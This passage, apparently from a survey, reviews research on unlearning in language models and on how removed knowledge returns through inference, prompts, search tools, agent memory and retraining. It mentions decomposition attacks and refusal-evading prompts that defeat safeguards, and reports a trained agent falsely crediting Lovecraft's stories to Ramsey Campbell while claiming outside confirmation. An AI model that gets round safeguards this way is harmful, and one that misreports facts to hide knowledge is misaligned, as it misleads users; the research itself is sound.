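
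The model may also have adapted Prim's algorithm, which it had not unlearned and which has nearly the same structure as the unlearned algorithm but solves a different problem. In one failed attempt, the model proposed handling points in order of distance, then dropped the idea because "that's for Prim's algorithm".

The result for Kadane's algorithm, which finds the run of consecutive numbers in a list with the largest sum, is just as ambiguous. Qwen Thinking revealed nothing about the algorithm on any test question, yet wrote a working version in 96% of attempts. The algorithm is simple enough that the model could have reinvented it. But the model may also have kept the ability to write the code from memory, because the forget set contained only questions about concepts, and other experiments have found that unlearning one form of question can leave the knowledge available in another. A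 retain-only model would help to separate these explanations, but the researchers considered it too expensive to train.

They therefore treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on how often a model could invent the algorithm. They reason that leftover knowledge can only help, so a model that had never seen the algorithm should do no better. If this is right, failures are more informative than successes, because a success may depend on leftover knowledge.

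The bound could be too low, though. The researchers told the judge to penalise any response that correctly stated the algorithm's core mechanism, even if the model presented it as a fresh derivation. Training may therefore have taught the models to avoid deriving the algorithm as well as recalling it, whereas a model that had never seen the algorithm wouldn't have had that training. To reduce this risk, the researchers kept the programming tasks out of the forget set. They also point out that hints restored performance, but a step-by-step hint contains the mechanism, so it doesn't test whether training discouraged the model from deriving it.

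Their other experiment shows that a model can fail these tasks with all its knowledge intact. They left the weights unchanged and only prevented the model from writing the names of algorithms. Across four models, including two with about 30 billion weights, average success fell by 23 percentage points. Qwen Thinking's success with Pollard's rho, a method for finding factors of large numbers, fell from 75% to zero.

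Some of this drop is a side effect of the block, which also removed fragments of ordinary words and lowered the models' mathematics scores by six points on average. Still, the names seem to help models retrieve the methods. Unlearning sometimes had a larger effect than blocking the names. With names blocked, Qwen Thinking still solved 99% of attempts with the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm (KMP), a fast way to search text, but it solved none that way after unlearning.

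Feedback from a verifier raised Qwen Thinking's average success rate but not the number of algorithms it recovered, which was ten of 20 in every setting. The average was 20.5% without a verifier, 30.1% when the model verified its own attempts and 36.6% when a stronger model verified them. Without feedback, its later attempts became shorter, and it sometimes gave up or attributed its failure to the task.

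### What stronger models can derive

Unlearning experiments on models with 4 to 12 billion weights are too narrow to support the researchers' conclusion that current language models have limited ability to invent foundational algorithms. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checking programs.

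Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another old conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the conjecture concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

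Nobody had written these proofs before, so no model could have recalled them. This makes them clearer evidence of derivation than any success after unlearning. They also suggest that removing a method will give less protection as models improve. A small model that has lost Strassen's seven products may be unable to find them again, but a system that can prove open theorems might be able to. This applies only to knowledge that follows from general principles, so a model can't derive a private person's address, however good it is at mathematics.

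### Unlearning as a test of discovery

The algorithm experiment applied an idea from Yang's *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025). People who claim that AI can make scientific discoveries have to show that a model isn't just repeating its training data. To test this, Yang proposes removing a known result from a model and checking whether the model can find it again. The paper reports no experiments.

The developer would have to remove more than the result. Yang defines a forget-closure, which includes:

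- direct statements of the result, such as its proof or code
- paraphrases and other formulations with the same answer
- intermediate results that imply it
- chains of several steps that lead to it

The model would then receive only a permitted set of axioms and tools. An outside program would check its answer, using a proof checker for a theorem or hidden tests for an algorithm. Yang also proposes checking for leftover knowledge by asking paraphrased and multi-hop questions, looking for traces in the model's activations, and testing whether a little retraining brings the result back.

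The hardest part is deciding where the closure ends. A theorem follows from the axioms, so the developer has to leave some of its premises in place, or the model would have nothing to work from. How much they leave determines how hard the test is. Yang uses KMP as an example and suggests that a model might rederive it by reasoning about prefix functions. But the prefix function is the central idea of KMP, so a model that still knows it has much less left to discover.

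The algorithm experiment removed far less than a full closure, and the models still never recovered KMP without general or detailed hints. Removing more would make a success more convincing but a failure harder to interpret, because the model might have lost too much. Yang's check on general ability used unrelated test questions, so it might miss damage to closely related knowledge.

Current unlearning methods probably don't remove knowledge thoroughly enough to test whether a model can work it out again. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) introduces a benchmark for removing individual scientific claims and finds that existing methods often suppress them only superficially. A model that seems to rediscover such a claim might therefore never have lost it.

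### A city without a name

Deleting documents before training avoids this problem, because the model never learns the removed statement. But the remaining documents may contain clues to it. In the Camila example, a person collects facts from the model and applies a rule to them. A model might also combine clues itself during training.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this by replacing the names of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) with code names, such as City 50337 for Paris. They then wrote questions and answers about the distance or direction between each hidden city and known ones. One example gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km.

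A city's distance from Sydney only places it somewhere on a circle around Sydney. Its distance from a second city narrows this to the points where the two circles cross, and a third distance usually leaves only one. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't work out the answer from a nearby city. They also added small errors to the distances, so that the model couldn't match them with figures it had memorised.

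They trained GPT-3.5 on 25,225 of these examples, about 5,000 for each hidden city, and repeated this with ten copies of the model. Then they asked what City 50337 was. The prompt contained no distances, and the model wrote out no reasoning. On average, the models named the correct city 56% of the time. The models could also use the answer. When asked to choose a common food in the hidden city from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, they gave the correct one a probability of 57%.

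To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers checked how often the models gave each answer when asked about a different hidden city. The models gave the correct answers clearly more often than this baseline.

They also put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 that had not been trained on them, again allowing no written reasoning, and this essentially failed. The trained model was therefore unlikely to have solved the problem by recalling its training examples when asked, and the researchers conclude that it had probably worked out the cities during training. They call this inductive out-of-context reasoning because the evidence is in the training data rather than in the context (the prompt).

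### Where the inference fails

Results on the other tasks were uneven. After training on pairs of inputs and outputs, GPT-3.5 could define most of the simplest functions, such as adding 14, but struggled with those that combined multiplication and addition. When the researchers mixed the outputs of two functions without naming either, the model identified the pair more often than it would have by chance, but did poorly.

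In another task, the models predicted individual tosses of biased coins. They were not very accurate when asked whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. But the probabilities they assigned to the answers were enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly, so some of what they had inferred did not show up in their usual answers.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. Even so, the researchers thought models of that time were unlikely to reconstruct dangerous knowledge this way, because doing so would require much more complex inferences from messier data.

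Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) reached a more negative conclusion in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*. They invented people with names such as XenoGlimmer and taught models simple facts about their birth years. For example, they might teach a model that one person was born in 2010 and that another was born in the same year, then ask it for the second person's birth year.

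The main model, Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, answered 5% of these questions correctly, no better than guessing among 20 years. Placing the two facts next to each other in the training data raised this only to 6%. When the facts were in the prompt instead, the model answered every question correctly. Across the six tasks about birth years, its accuracy was 85–100% with the facts in the prompt and close to chance without them. Four other models had the same weakness.

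Hu and colleagues traced the problem mainly to recalling the facts rather than combining them. When they trained the model to state two people's birth years before saying whether the years matched, its accuracy rose to 93.5%. But when it first had to recall who shared a birth year with a given person, it never named the right person. A model that writes out its reasoning might therefore make some inferences that these models couldn't.

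The two studies may be compatible. In the city experiment, thousands of examples pointed to the same place, and the model already knew a lot about Paris. Hu and colleagues' models had to combine separate facts about people who existed only in the new data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may also have been more capable than the models Hu and colleagues trained.

### Linking a code name to something familiar

Later work supports the idea that prior knowledge matters. Wang, Engels and colleagues repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). The model almost never made the inference when they trained every layer, but it sometimes did when they trained only one well-chosen layer. That layer had learned to add nearly the same vector to the model's activations regardless of the text, and training such a vector directly worked at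 least as well.

Their explanation is that the model already represents the concept, and training steers the code name towards it. If so, the model would need much less reasoning than the results suggest. The city experiment would also be a poor guide to whether a model could rebuild a fully deleted concept, because Paris was in the model all along and the model only reconstructed a missing link between two labels.

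That kind of link can still be sensitive. Suppose a developer replaces a patient's name with a code in some records, while other documents describe the same person by name. If both contain enough matching details, the model might connect the code to the name. None of these experiments tested this case, and most private people appear in far fewer documents than Paris does.

Another study shows how unreliable the inference can be. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, but not on any of their conversations. One chatbot, Pangolin, always replied in German. When the prompt included some German replies, GPT-4o often identified itself as Pangolin. It mostly failed to name the other two, and for one of them, examples of that chatbot's behaviour made the correct name less likely.

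*Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) taught models facts about fictitious people, such as where they lived and what language they spoke. One version paired every city with the wrong language to test whether models would learn false connections as well as true ones. The results depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, so the researchers tried six rates and reported the best. A developer whose model draws no inferences at one rate can't assume that it would draw none at another.

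Training can also generalize in ways that nobody intended. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act as if it were living in the 19th century, although none of its training examples included an instruction to do so.

### What deleting documents can miss

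A developer who filters training data usually looks for documents that contain the unwanted fact. All 25,225 examples in the city experiment would pass this check, because each gives only a harmless distance or direction. The developer would have to recognise that the examples together identify Paris, and then decide how many to remove. Removing a few hundred would probably change little, since a handful of distances is enough to locate a city.

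If the model still infers the fact, retraining it on the same filtered data won't help, because the new model can make the same inference. As in the Camila example, matching the retain-only model is not enough to keep the fact secret, so the developer has to search the documents and also test the trained model.

Treutlein and colleagues created their data to test for this kind of inference. Nobody in these studies deleted a fact from a full training set and then checked whether the model had inferred it from the rest. The risk that a model will infer a deleted fact is probably greatest for facts with many consistent traces in the data, such as the location of a large city, and smallest for facts with few. Deletion should therefore work best for an obscure detail about a private person, if the developer can find every copy.

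## Do prompts, search and memory give the knowledge back?

Even if a developer deletes every relevant document and the model can't infer their contents from the rest, users can supply the missing knowledge later. Someone can paste a page about Stephen King into the prompt, or connect the model to a search engine that finds one. Shumailov and colleagues argue that even thorough unlearning therefore can't control what a model does.

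Their argument is about developers who want a model to be unable to do something, such as help with weapons. They leave out privacy requests, which aim to undo the effect of particular training data. If M is the original model, M̂ is the unlearned one and x is a question about the removed material, they claim that some prompt makes the two models behave alike:

M̂(prompt + x) ≈ M(x)

The paper reports no experiments. Its claim holds only if someone can describe the removed material well enough, and the model can learn from that description and still has the background knowledge needed to apply it.

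Experiments designed for other purposes suggest that models can often use knowledge they are given. Hu and colleagues' models combined facts about birth years far better when the facts were in the prompt. Unlearned models regained most of their ability to write the removed algorithms when given step-by-step descriptions, though one Qwen model never produced Strassen's algorithm even with such a description.

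The user also has to find the description. Someone who pastes King's date of birth into a prompt gains nothing when the model repeats it. The argument is stronger for knowledge that is easy to look up but hard to apply, because the model then adds something the user didn't supply.

Shumailov and colleagues want developers to filter prompts and replies, but they expect filters to fail too, since the same request can be harmless in one context and harmful in another. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) find in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that splitting a request into harmless-looking parts can defeat safeguards that judge each part alone. A model that refuses to discuss one particular recipe can also show a malicious user which recipe matters.

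### Models that never read the text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, came close to testing the argument on perfectly unlearned models. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to WMDP's biology questions. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

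The researchers couldn't rely on WMDP's multiple-choice scores alone to check that the knowledge was missing. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore also had the models judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance.

They then used another language model to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone who could see the abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well, and so did the unfiltered one.

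The result supports Shumailov and colleagues, but the test was easy. Each abstract contained the answer, so a model only had to find it. A model without the background knowledge might do much worse if it had to explain a difficult paper or combine several.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its activations on hazardous text bear no relation to the original ones. Models trained this way often failed to answer even with the abstract in the prompt. Circuit breaking resembles RMU, which Ren and colleagues class as suppression. Suppression can therefore keep a model from using information in its prompt, which removal can't do, because suppression interferes with any text on the subject, whatever its source.

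Pan and Wang found that with RMU, a conversation about the removed subject can ruin answers to unrelated questions, and circuit breaking may have the same drawback. Circuit breaking also failed once the researchers trained the models further on the subject, which anyone can do with an openly released model.

### An unlearned model with a search engine

Users seldom need to supply the text themselves, because many models now work as agents, which can call tools such as web search and read the results before answering. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared unlearned models with and without such tools.

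The tests used 100 of the famous people in RWKU and the Harry Potter part of MUSE. The agents could search the web, Wikipedia and a local database of documents about famous people or passages from the books. The table shows scores on the removed facts, where lower scores mean better forgetting. The last column refers to a further stage of training, described below.

| Model and test set | Original | Original with tools | After NPO | After NPO, with tools | After second stage, with tools |
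|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RWKU | 57.7 | 74.6 | 44.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RWKU | 49.3 | 67.6 | 35.1 | 61.7 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, RWKU | 58.2 | 86.7 | 28.3 | 86.0 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, MUSE | 37.9 | 43.3 | 9.7 | 29.8 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MUSE | 17.7 | 34.9 | 10.0 | 32.9 | 22.4 |

In every row, tools undid much or nearly all of NPO's effect. With Qwen3-8B on RWKU, the unlearned agent scored within a point of the original, so unlearning made little difference once the model could search.

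Some of what Chen and colleagues describe as recovered knowledge was new to the models. On RWKU, all three unlearned models scored higher with tools than the original models had without them. In one example, the researchers asked which collection of novellas marked Stephen King's major departure from horror. The original model, which had not undergone unlearning, wrongly answered *The Dark Tower* without search but found *Different Seasons* with it.

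Some answers may also have come from the weights. When asked where King was born, the NPO model without tools answered that Robert Louis Stevenson was born in Edinburgh. With tools, its answer stated that the search had found no birthplace, then correctly gave Portland, Maine from "general knowledge". If that account is accurate, the fact was residual knowledge, and trying to search only helped the model retrieve it.

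These results are close to a best case for search because the subjects were famous people. Information about them is widely available, and the researchers had put documents about them in a database. An agent would find less about someone who appears on one obscure page.

### Do longer answers explain the higher scores?

The RWKU scores could exaggerate the effect of tools if agents write longer answers. They measure recall, which is the largest share of the correct answer's words that can be found in the same order in the reply, even if other words come between them. Adding words to a reply can therefore raise its score but never lower it.

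This probably explains little of the increase. The instructions asked for a short answer with or without tools, and many of the correct answers are only a few words long, such as "Different Seasons", so a rambling reply would rarely match them by accident. The NPO version of Qwen3-4B scored 44.6 on its own and 45.8 in the agent software with the tools turned off. Turning the tools on raised its score to 68.6.

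In another test, the researchers told the agent to return its search results word for word. The score fell to 62.2, when it should have risen if length were the main cause. These checks don't rule out a small effect of length, because search results may lead a model to write more. A measure that penalised extra words would settle whether there is one.

### Training the model not to use what it finds

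Turning the tools off would prevent the leak, but it would also make the agent useless for other work, and a company that releases a model can't control which tools others connect to it. Chen and colleagues therefore added a second stage of training, in which the unlearned model practises answering questions with tools. Another model judges each complete attempt, including the searches. For a question about a removed fact, the rewards are:

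- +1 for a refusal or an uninformative reply
- +0.3 for an ambiguous reply that doesn't clearly leak the answer
- −0.5 for trying to find the answer without exposing it
- −1 if information about the target appears anywhere in the attempt
- −2 if the final reply reveals the answer

For other questions, the model gets +1 for a correct and helpful reply and −1 for an unnecessary refusal. This is meant to stop it from refusing everything.

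The model makes four attempts at each question. Training then adjusts the probability of each attempt according to how its reward compares with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose the four attempts earn +1, −0.5, −2 and −2. The average is −0.875, so training makes the refusal much more likely and the two leaking replies less likely. It also makes the search that exposed nothing slightly more likely, because its score of −0.5 is above average.

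On RWKU, the second stage cut the agent's score for Qwen3-4B from 68.6 to 47.5. With its tools turned off, the same model scored 45.1, so tools now added only 2.4 points. The rest of the score reflects how little NPO had removed. Accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 60.6 to 55.8.

Simpler training on fixed refusals lowered the agent's score only to 59.9. But the result of the second stage depends on the judge. With a slightly larger judge, which agreed less often with human raters, the score was 60.0.

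The model still used tools on 64% of the questions about removed facts, down from 77%. It had apparently learned to ignore some of what it found, but it didn't always refuse honestly. After a search about *The Lurking Fear*, it credited H. P. Lovecraft's stories to another writer, Ramsey Campbell, and said that "external knowledge" confirmed this. The forgetting score counts such an answer as a success.

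Whoever builds the agent can also partly override the training with instructions. When the instructions required the model to search before answering, its score rose from 47.5 to 59.6, still far below the 89.9 for the model with NPO alone.

### When tools made the answers worse

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, got nearly the opposite result for search. They used three methods to make each of two models unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors, which produced six unlearned models. They then gave these models a memory of stored notes, a search tool limited to a fixed set of local pages, or both. The table shows average scores.

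| Setting | Removed authors | Retained authors |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 29.7 | 34.9 |
| With memory | 33.7 | 56.8 |
| With search | 12.9 | 17.3 |
| With both | 20.6 | 39.8 |

Memory raised the score on removed authors for five of the six models. Search lowered the scores on both groups for all six, so it made the agents worse at answering questions in general.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the search results may have conflicted with what the Llama models still had in their weights. Between 24% and 58% of the Qwen models' replies were empty. Lin and colleagues accept that the low scores on retained authors limit the conclusions they can support about recovery through tools. In Chen and colleagues' study, tools raised the scores on retained facts after NPO, which shows that the agents could use the tools.

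The two studies probably also differ in whether the answer was available. Lin and colleagues write that memory "restores access" to the removed knowledge, but in the caption of their overview diagram they write that neither the memory nor the pages held any record of the removed authors. The averages fit the caption better, because memory added 22 points on the retained authors and only 4 on the removed ones, which would be strange if it held notes on both.

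In one counterexample, a model was asked about the early life of Raven Marais, a removed author. With memory, it correctly mentioned that Marais's mother was a zoologist, which it had left out without memory. Either the notes did contain something about Marais, or they helped the model use knowledge still in its weights. The benchmark's design includes a retain-only agent that could have helped explain this, but the paper reports no scores for it.

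The scoring differs as well. Lin and colleagues count the words that the reply and the correct answer share, then penalise both missing and extra words:

F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in reply + words in correct answer)

If the correct answer has 20 words and a 60-word reply contains all of them, recall is 100% but F1 is 50%. TOFU's answers are often full sentences, so a reply that gives the right fact in very few words also loses points. Some of the drop with search may therefore come from a change in style. But one model with the search tool, when asked about Marais, described the childhood of a different author, Simon Makoni, which is a factual error.

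So the experiment is weak evidence about whether a working search brings an answer back, and Chen and colleagues' results are better evidence for cases where the information is easy to find. But Lin and colleagues show that testing the model alone can mislead. Of the three unlearned versions of Qwen, the one that revealed the least on its own (a score of 16.8) revealed the most with memory and search (36.9). It hardly ever used the search tool, so most of that increase must have come from adding memory.

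### Facts that pass between memory and weights

An agent with memory also writes new notes as it works, so a removed fact can return after both the weights and the memory seemed clean. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this backflow in *Agentic Unlearning*. Suppose a developer removes a patient's diagnosis from the weights but leaves it in a stored note. The agent reads the note, mentions the diagnosis in a reply, and saves a summary of the conversation, creating a second copy. If the developer later trains the model on those conversations, the diagnosis returns to the weights. If the developer instead clears only the memory, the model can still state the diagnosis from its weights, and the agent can save it again.

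Their system starts with the memory, where it blocks the unwanted notes from searches and then follows links to every summary or other record that came from them. It deletes a record if all its sources are gone, and is supposed to keep one that also draws on retained notes. This preserves useful records, but a summary of ten notes may still contain the fact from the one that was deleted. The paper's formula, however, would delete every record that came from a forgotten note.

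The system then trains the model to answer questions about the removed material with near-total uncertainty, as a randomly initialised model would, while ordinary training preserves the rest of its knowledge.

Wang and colleagues tested this on published medical exam questions, which stood in for private records. With 100 questions to forget from one exam, the agent's accuracy on them was 73.0% after changing both the weights and the memory, 74.3% after changing only the weights, and 85.7% after changing only the memory. By this measure, nearly all the forgetting came from the weights. Changing the memory did help with a privacy test that uses a model's errors to infer whether it trained on a particular question.

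These figures aren't strong evidence that backflow is common. They are also hard to interpret as forgetting, because the agent answered 92.5% of new questions from the same exam correctly, and an agent that had never seen the 100 questions should have done about as well on them. The agent scored only 73% on them, so it was avoiding answers it could have worked out, which is over-suppression.

### Asking an agent to forget

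Deleting a fact from an agent's memory should be easier than removing it from a model's weights, because the memory contains a record that someone can find and erase. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents delete facts when users ask. They built 50 long conversations between invented users and an assistant, containing 135 requests to forget something. Some requests named a single fact, such as a home address. Others covered a combination of facts, a whole category such as medical information, everything from a certain period, or a conclusion the agent could draw from other facts. The rest asked the agent to replace an old fact with a new one.

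An agent that never stored the address would seem to have forgotten it perfectly. To rule this out, the researchers made a second version of each conversation, with small talk in place of the requests to forget. An agent got credit for forgetting a fact only if it could state that fact after the second version. The table gives results, in percent, for agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna.

| Memory system | Remembers facts | Forgets on request | Keeps other facts | Resists attempts to extract the fact |
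|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in the prompt | 84.4 | 26.8 | 73.3 | 27.6 |
| Naive RAG | 75.9 | 14.7 | 67.3 | 12.9 |
| LangMem | 50.4 | 37.9 | 20.0 | 25.6 |
| Mem0 | 89.7 | 8.5 | 80.0 | 4.7 |
| A-MEM | 80.4 | 33.0 | 59.3 | 24.7 |
| LightMem | 92.9 | 17.9 | 88.0 | 18.0 |
| SimpleMem | 93.3 | 16.1 | 82.7 | 18.7 |

Across three underlying models, no system fully carried out more than 1.5% of the requests, or two out of 135. This measure is very strict, because an agent has to correctly answer every question about a request and three more about facts it should have kept, which comes to about 15 questions on average. An agent with an independent 90% chance of getting each one right would pass only about a fifth of the time. But the separate scores in the table are also poor, so the strict measure isn't the main reason for the low pass rate.

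Xie and colleagues traced many of the failures to the design of the memory systems. Naive RAG stores every turn of the conversation and cannot delete any, so it keeps both the address and the request to forget it. SimpleMem condenses each stretch of conversation once and never revises it, so a request to forget affects only the stretch in which it appears. LangMem can delete, but with GPT-5.6-Luna as the underlying model it kept only 20.0% of the facts that nobody had asked it to forget, compared with 74.0% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

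Replacing a fact seemed to work much better. With the two stronger underlying models, every system gave the new value at least 62% of the time. But the old value often stayed in memory, and no system withstood more than 31% of the attempts to extract it. So someone who tells an agent their new address may wrongly assume that the old one is gone.

All the conversations are synthetic and come from one process, so real requests might be easier or harder. The failures caused by a missing delete function would also occur with real users.

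### Hiding documents from a search

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. In *C²U in RAG*, Duan, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to keep unwanted material out of the prompt without changing the documents or the search index. This can help when a document mixes the unwanted subject with useful content, since deleting the document would lose both.

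The search software converts each query and document into a long list of numbers that represents a direction, then returns the documents whose directions are closest to the query's. The researchers use 20 example documents to find the direction that represents the unwanted subject, then rotate the query away from it. To protect other searches, they limit the rotation to 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees.

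The change had a small effect. Before it, 94.7% of searches for an unwanted subject returned at least one document about that subject in the top five results, and afterwards 90.5% did. Some other methods had a much larger effect. One lowered the figure by 48 percentage points on average, but on a set of film data it also brought unwanted documents into many more unrelated searches. A filter given information on which documents covered the subject lowered the figure by 10.8 points without harming other searches.

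Duan and colleagues say their method suppresses retrieval but doesn't delete anything from a model. A developer who controls the documents and can identify the unwanted ones would do better to filter or delete them, but on the open web that choice belongs to whoever hosts the page.

### Is looking up a public fact a failure of unlearning?

Chen and colleagues count a sourced answer as a failure only when the developer must keep a fact from coming out at all and can't rely on whoever builds the agent to enforce this. Naming the source doesn't help in that case, because the reply still reveals the fact. If the developer promised only to remove the fact from the weights, finding it through search doesn't break that promise.

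In privacy cases, there is a good argument for the narrower promise. Taking a page down removes it for everyone, whereas a model that refuses to read it hides it only from that model's users. A refusal might also block harmless questions about other people with the same name.

But the private individual in the TOFU example, who appears in one Wikipedia article, doesn't want chatbots to answer questions about them. An agent that reads the article and answers does what they objected to. It may do more harm than the original model, by combining details from several pages into a profile that none of them contained. In 2014, the EU's highest court ruled in a Spanish case against Google that a search engine can be required to remove links from the results for a person's name, even when others host the pages. If courts applied the same reasoning to agents, the duty would presumably fall on whoever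 runs the search rather than the company that trained the model.

Much of what these tests count as leakage would not matter to a copyright owner. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent searches the Harry Potter books and correctly answers that Harry put gillyweed in his mouth before entering a lake. That answer doesn't infringe copyright because it only states a fact about the plot. An agent that printed the whole chapter could infringe, but the copy would come from the database, so the owner's complaint would mainly be about whoever supplied the text and whether they had a licence. A model trained to ignore the text also couldn't help a reader who owns the book find a scene.

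It makes most sense to call a lookup a failure when the knowledge is hazardous, because the harm doesn't depend on where the model got it. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the agent may add little, since anyone who can give a model a search tool can use the tool themselves. That is true of a simple fact, but less so of a technical paper that the person can find and only half understand, which is the case Bogen and colleagues raise. An agent can help that person by selecting, reading and explaining the right papers.

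Even so, removing knowledge from the weights can be useful, because it lets a company decide who gets that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running its own model could connect it to a database of sensitive research only for trusted users. This works only while the company controls the tools, because once it releases the weights, anyone can connect the model to whatever documents they have.

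## How can one tell leftover knowledge from deduction, guessing or new learning?

Suppose an unlearned model with no search tool names Karachi as the birthplace of Hina Ameen, one of TOFU's invented authors. The fact may still be in its weights. The model may have guessed a large Pakistani city from her name, or deduced the answer from something it kept, such as where she went to school. Or the researchers may have accidentally taught it the answer through the wording of the test or extra training. The reply is the same in every case, so only comparisons can show where it came from.

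### Comparing with a model that never knew

The most useful comparison is with a retain-only model. If it also answers "Karachi", the unlearned model could have guessed or deduced the answer too. If the unlearned model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly and the retain-only model answers 22, only the difference of 8 is evidence of residual knowledge. Skow and colleagues include this subtraction in their measure of residual access. Two models trained on the same data can give different answers, so confirming a gap this small would require several retain-only models.

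Researchers can't separate guessing from deduction by comparing against a retain-only model, because that model can do both. They could train another model on data that also leaves out the supporting facts. If that model no longer answers "Karachi", the retain-only model probably deduced it.

Without a retain-only model, researchers have to estimate how often a guess would be right. The estimate has to account for tricks such as choosing the longest answer, which beats random guessing on WMDP's biology questions.

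It also helps to ask only questions that the original model could answer in the same form, and to use invented facts, though a model can still guess some of those.

### When the test supplies the answer

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some tests may put in the knowledge they appear to find. One such test uses a computer search to find a string of text that makes an unlearned model answer correctly when it comes before the question. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a string of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%. There are about 1,300 questions with four options each, and choosing among four options takes two bits of information. The correct answers therefore amount to

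1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

Each token is one of about 32,000, so the string can hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The string very probably didn't contain the answers to the more than a thousand other questions, even though it had room for all the correct answers. The earlier researchers tuned it on fewer than ten questions, whose answers come to less than 20 bits. It may, however, have contained a general trick for multiple-choice questions.

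Feng and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence. They trained a small Llama model on the biology test until it had memorised the answers, then tuned a string on that model using seven questions. Putting this string in front of each question raised the score of the ordinary version of the model from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have passed some answers to the ordinary model, or it may have helped that model use what it already knew. A string tuned on a model that had never seen the test would help distinguish these explanations.

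Extra training can also help a model answer questions it wasn't trained on. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors and trained Phi-1.5, a model older than TOFU, on between 100 and 500 of them. Its accuracy on other questions in the set rose significantly. They conclude that TOFU's forget and retain sets share patterns, so training on retained authors can improve answers about removed ones. The model may also have become better at multiple choice. The paper treats each question as being about a different person, but the set has ten questions per author, so some authors may have appeared in both the training and test questions. Whatever the reason, a similar gain in an unlearned model needn't be a sign of leftover knowledge.

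One existing measure limits how much a prompt can give away:

compression ratio = length of a text ÷ length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it

If the ratio is well above 1, the prompt is too short to contain the text, so much of it must come from the weights. Feng and colleagues recommend treating a high ratio as strong evidence that unlearning failed and a low ratio as inconclusive. The measure suits copied passages better than single facts, because an answer like "Karachi" is already about as short as a prompt can be.

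### What extra training can reveal

Feng and colleagues also cite a case where retraining gives convincing evidence of leftover knowledge. RMU had lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. Five harmless examples can't teach that much biology, so most of the knowledge must have stayed in the weights.

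With more examples, the model could be learning the material afresh. A fair test gives a retain-only model the same training, as Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) do in *OpenUnlearning*. They calculate

r = gain of the retain-only model ÷ gain of the unlearned model

If retraining adds 10 points to the retain-only model's score and 40 to the unlearned model's, the ratio r is 10/40, or 0.25. The unlearned model gained four times as much from the same data, which suggests that it had kept some of the knowledge. Dorna and colleagues use the ratio to grade scoring methods, but it also works as a control for new learning.

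Retraining can restore unlearned knowledge that no prompt recovers. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, unlearn paper abstracts and computer code in 100 successive requests. Its accuracy on this material fell from 78.9% to zero. They then tried five ways to restore the lost knowledge.

| Attempt | Accuracy on removed material |
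|---|---|
| Storing the weights at lower precision | 0.00% |
| Putting five examples from the forget set in the prompt | 0.01% |
| Paraphrasing the input | 0.03% |
| Adding a prompt designed to get round refusals | 0.03% |
| Retraining briefly on the forget set | 78.21% |

A developer who tried only prompts would have concluded that the material was gone. But the last row doesn't show that all of it had survived. For abstracts and code, accuracy presumably means the share of next words that the model predicts correctly, and a model can predict many of them from general knowledge of English and programming. Gradient ascent had destroyed that general ability. In a very similar run, accuracy on retained material fell from 65.5% to 6.2%. Retraining on the same amount of unrelated text restored accuracy on the removed material to 65.7%, so much of the recovery may have been in general ability.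 Comparison with a retain-only model would show how much of the 78.2% depends on having seen the removed texts.

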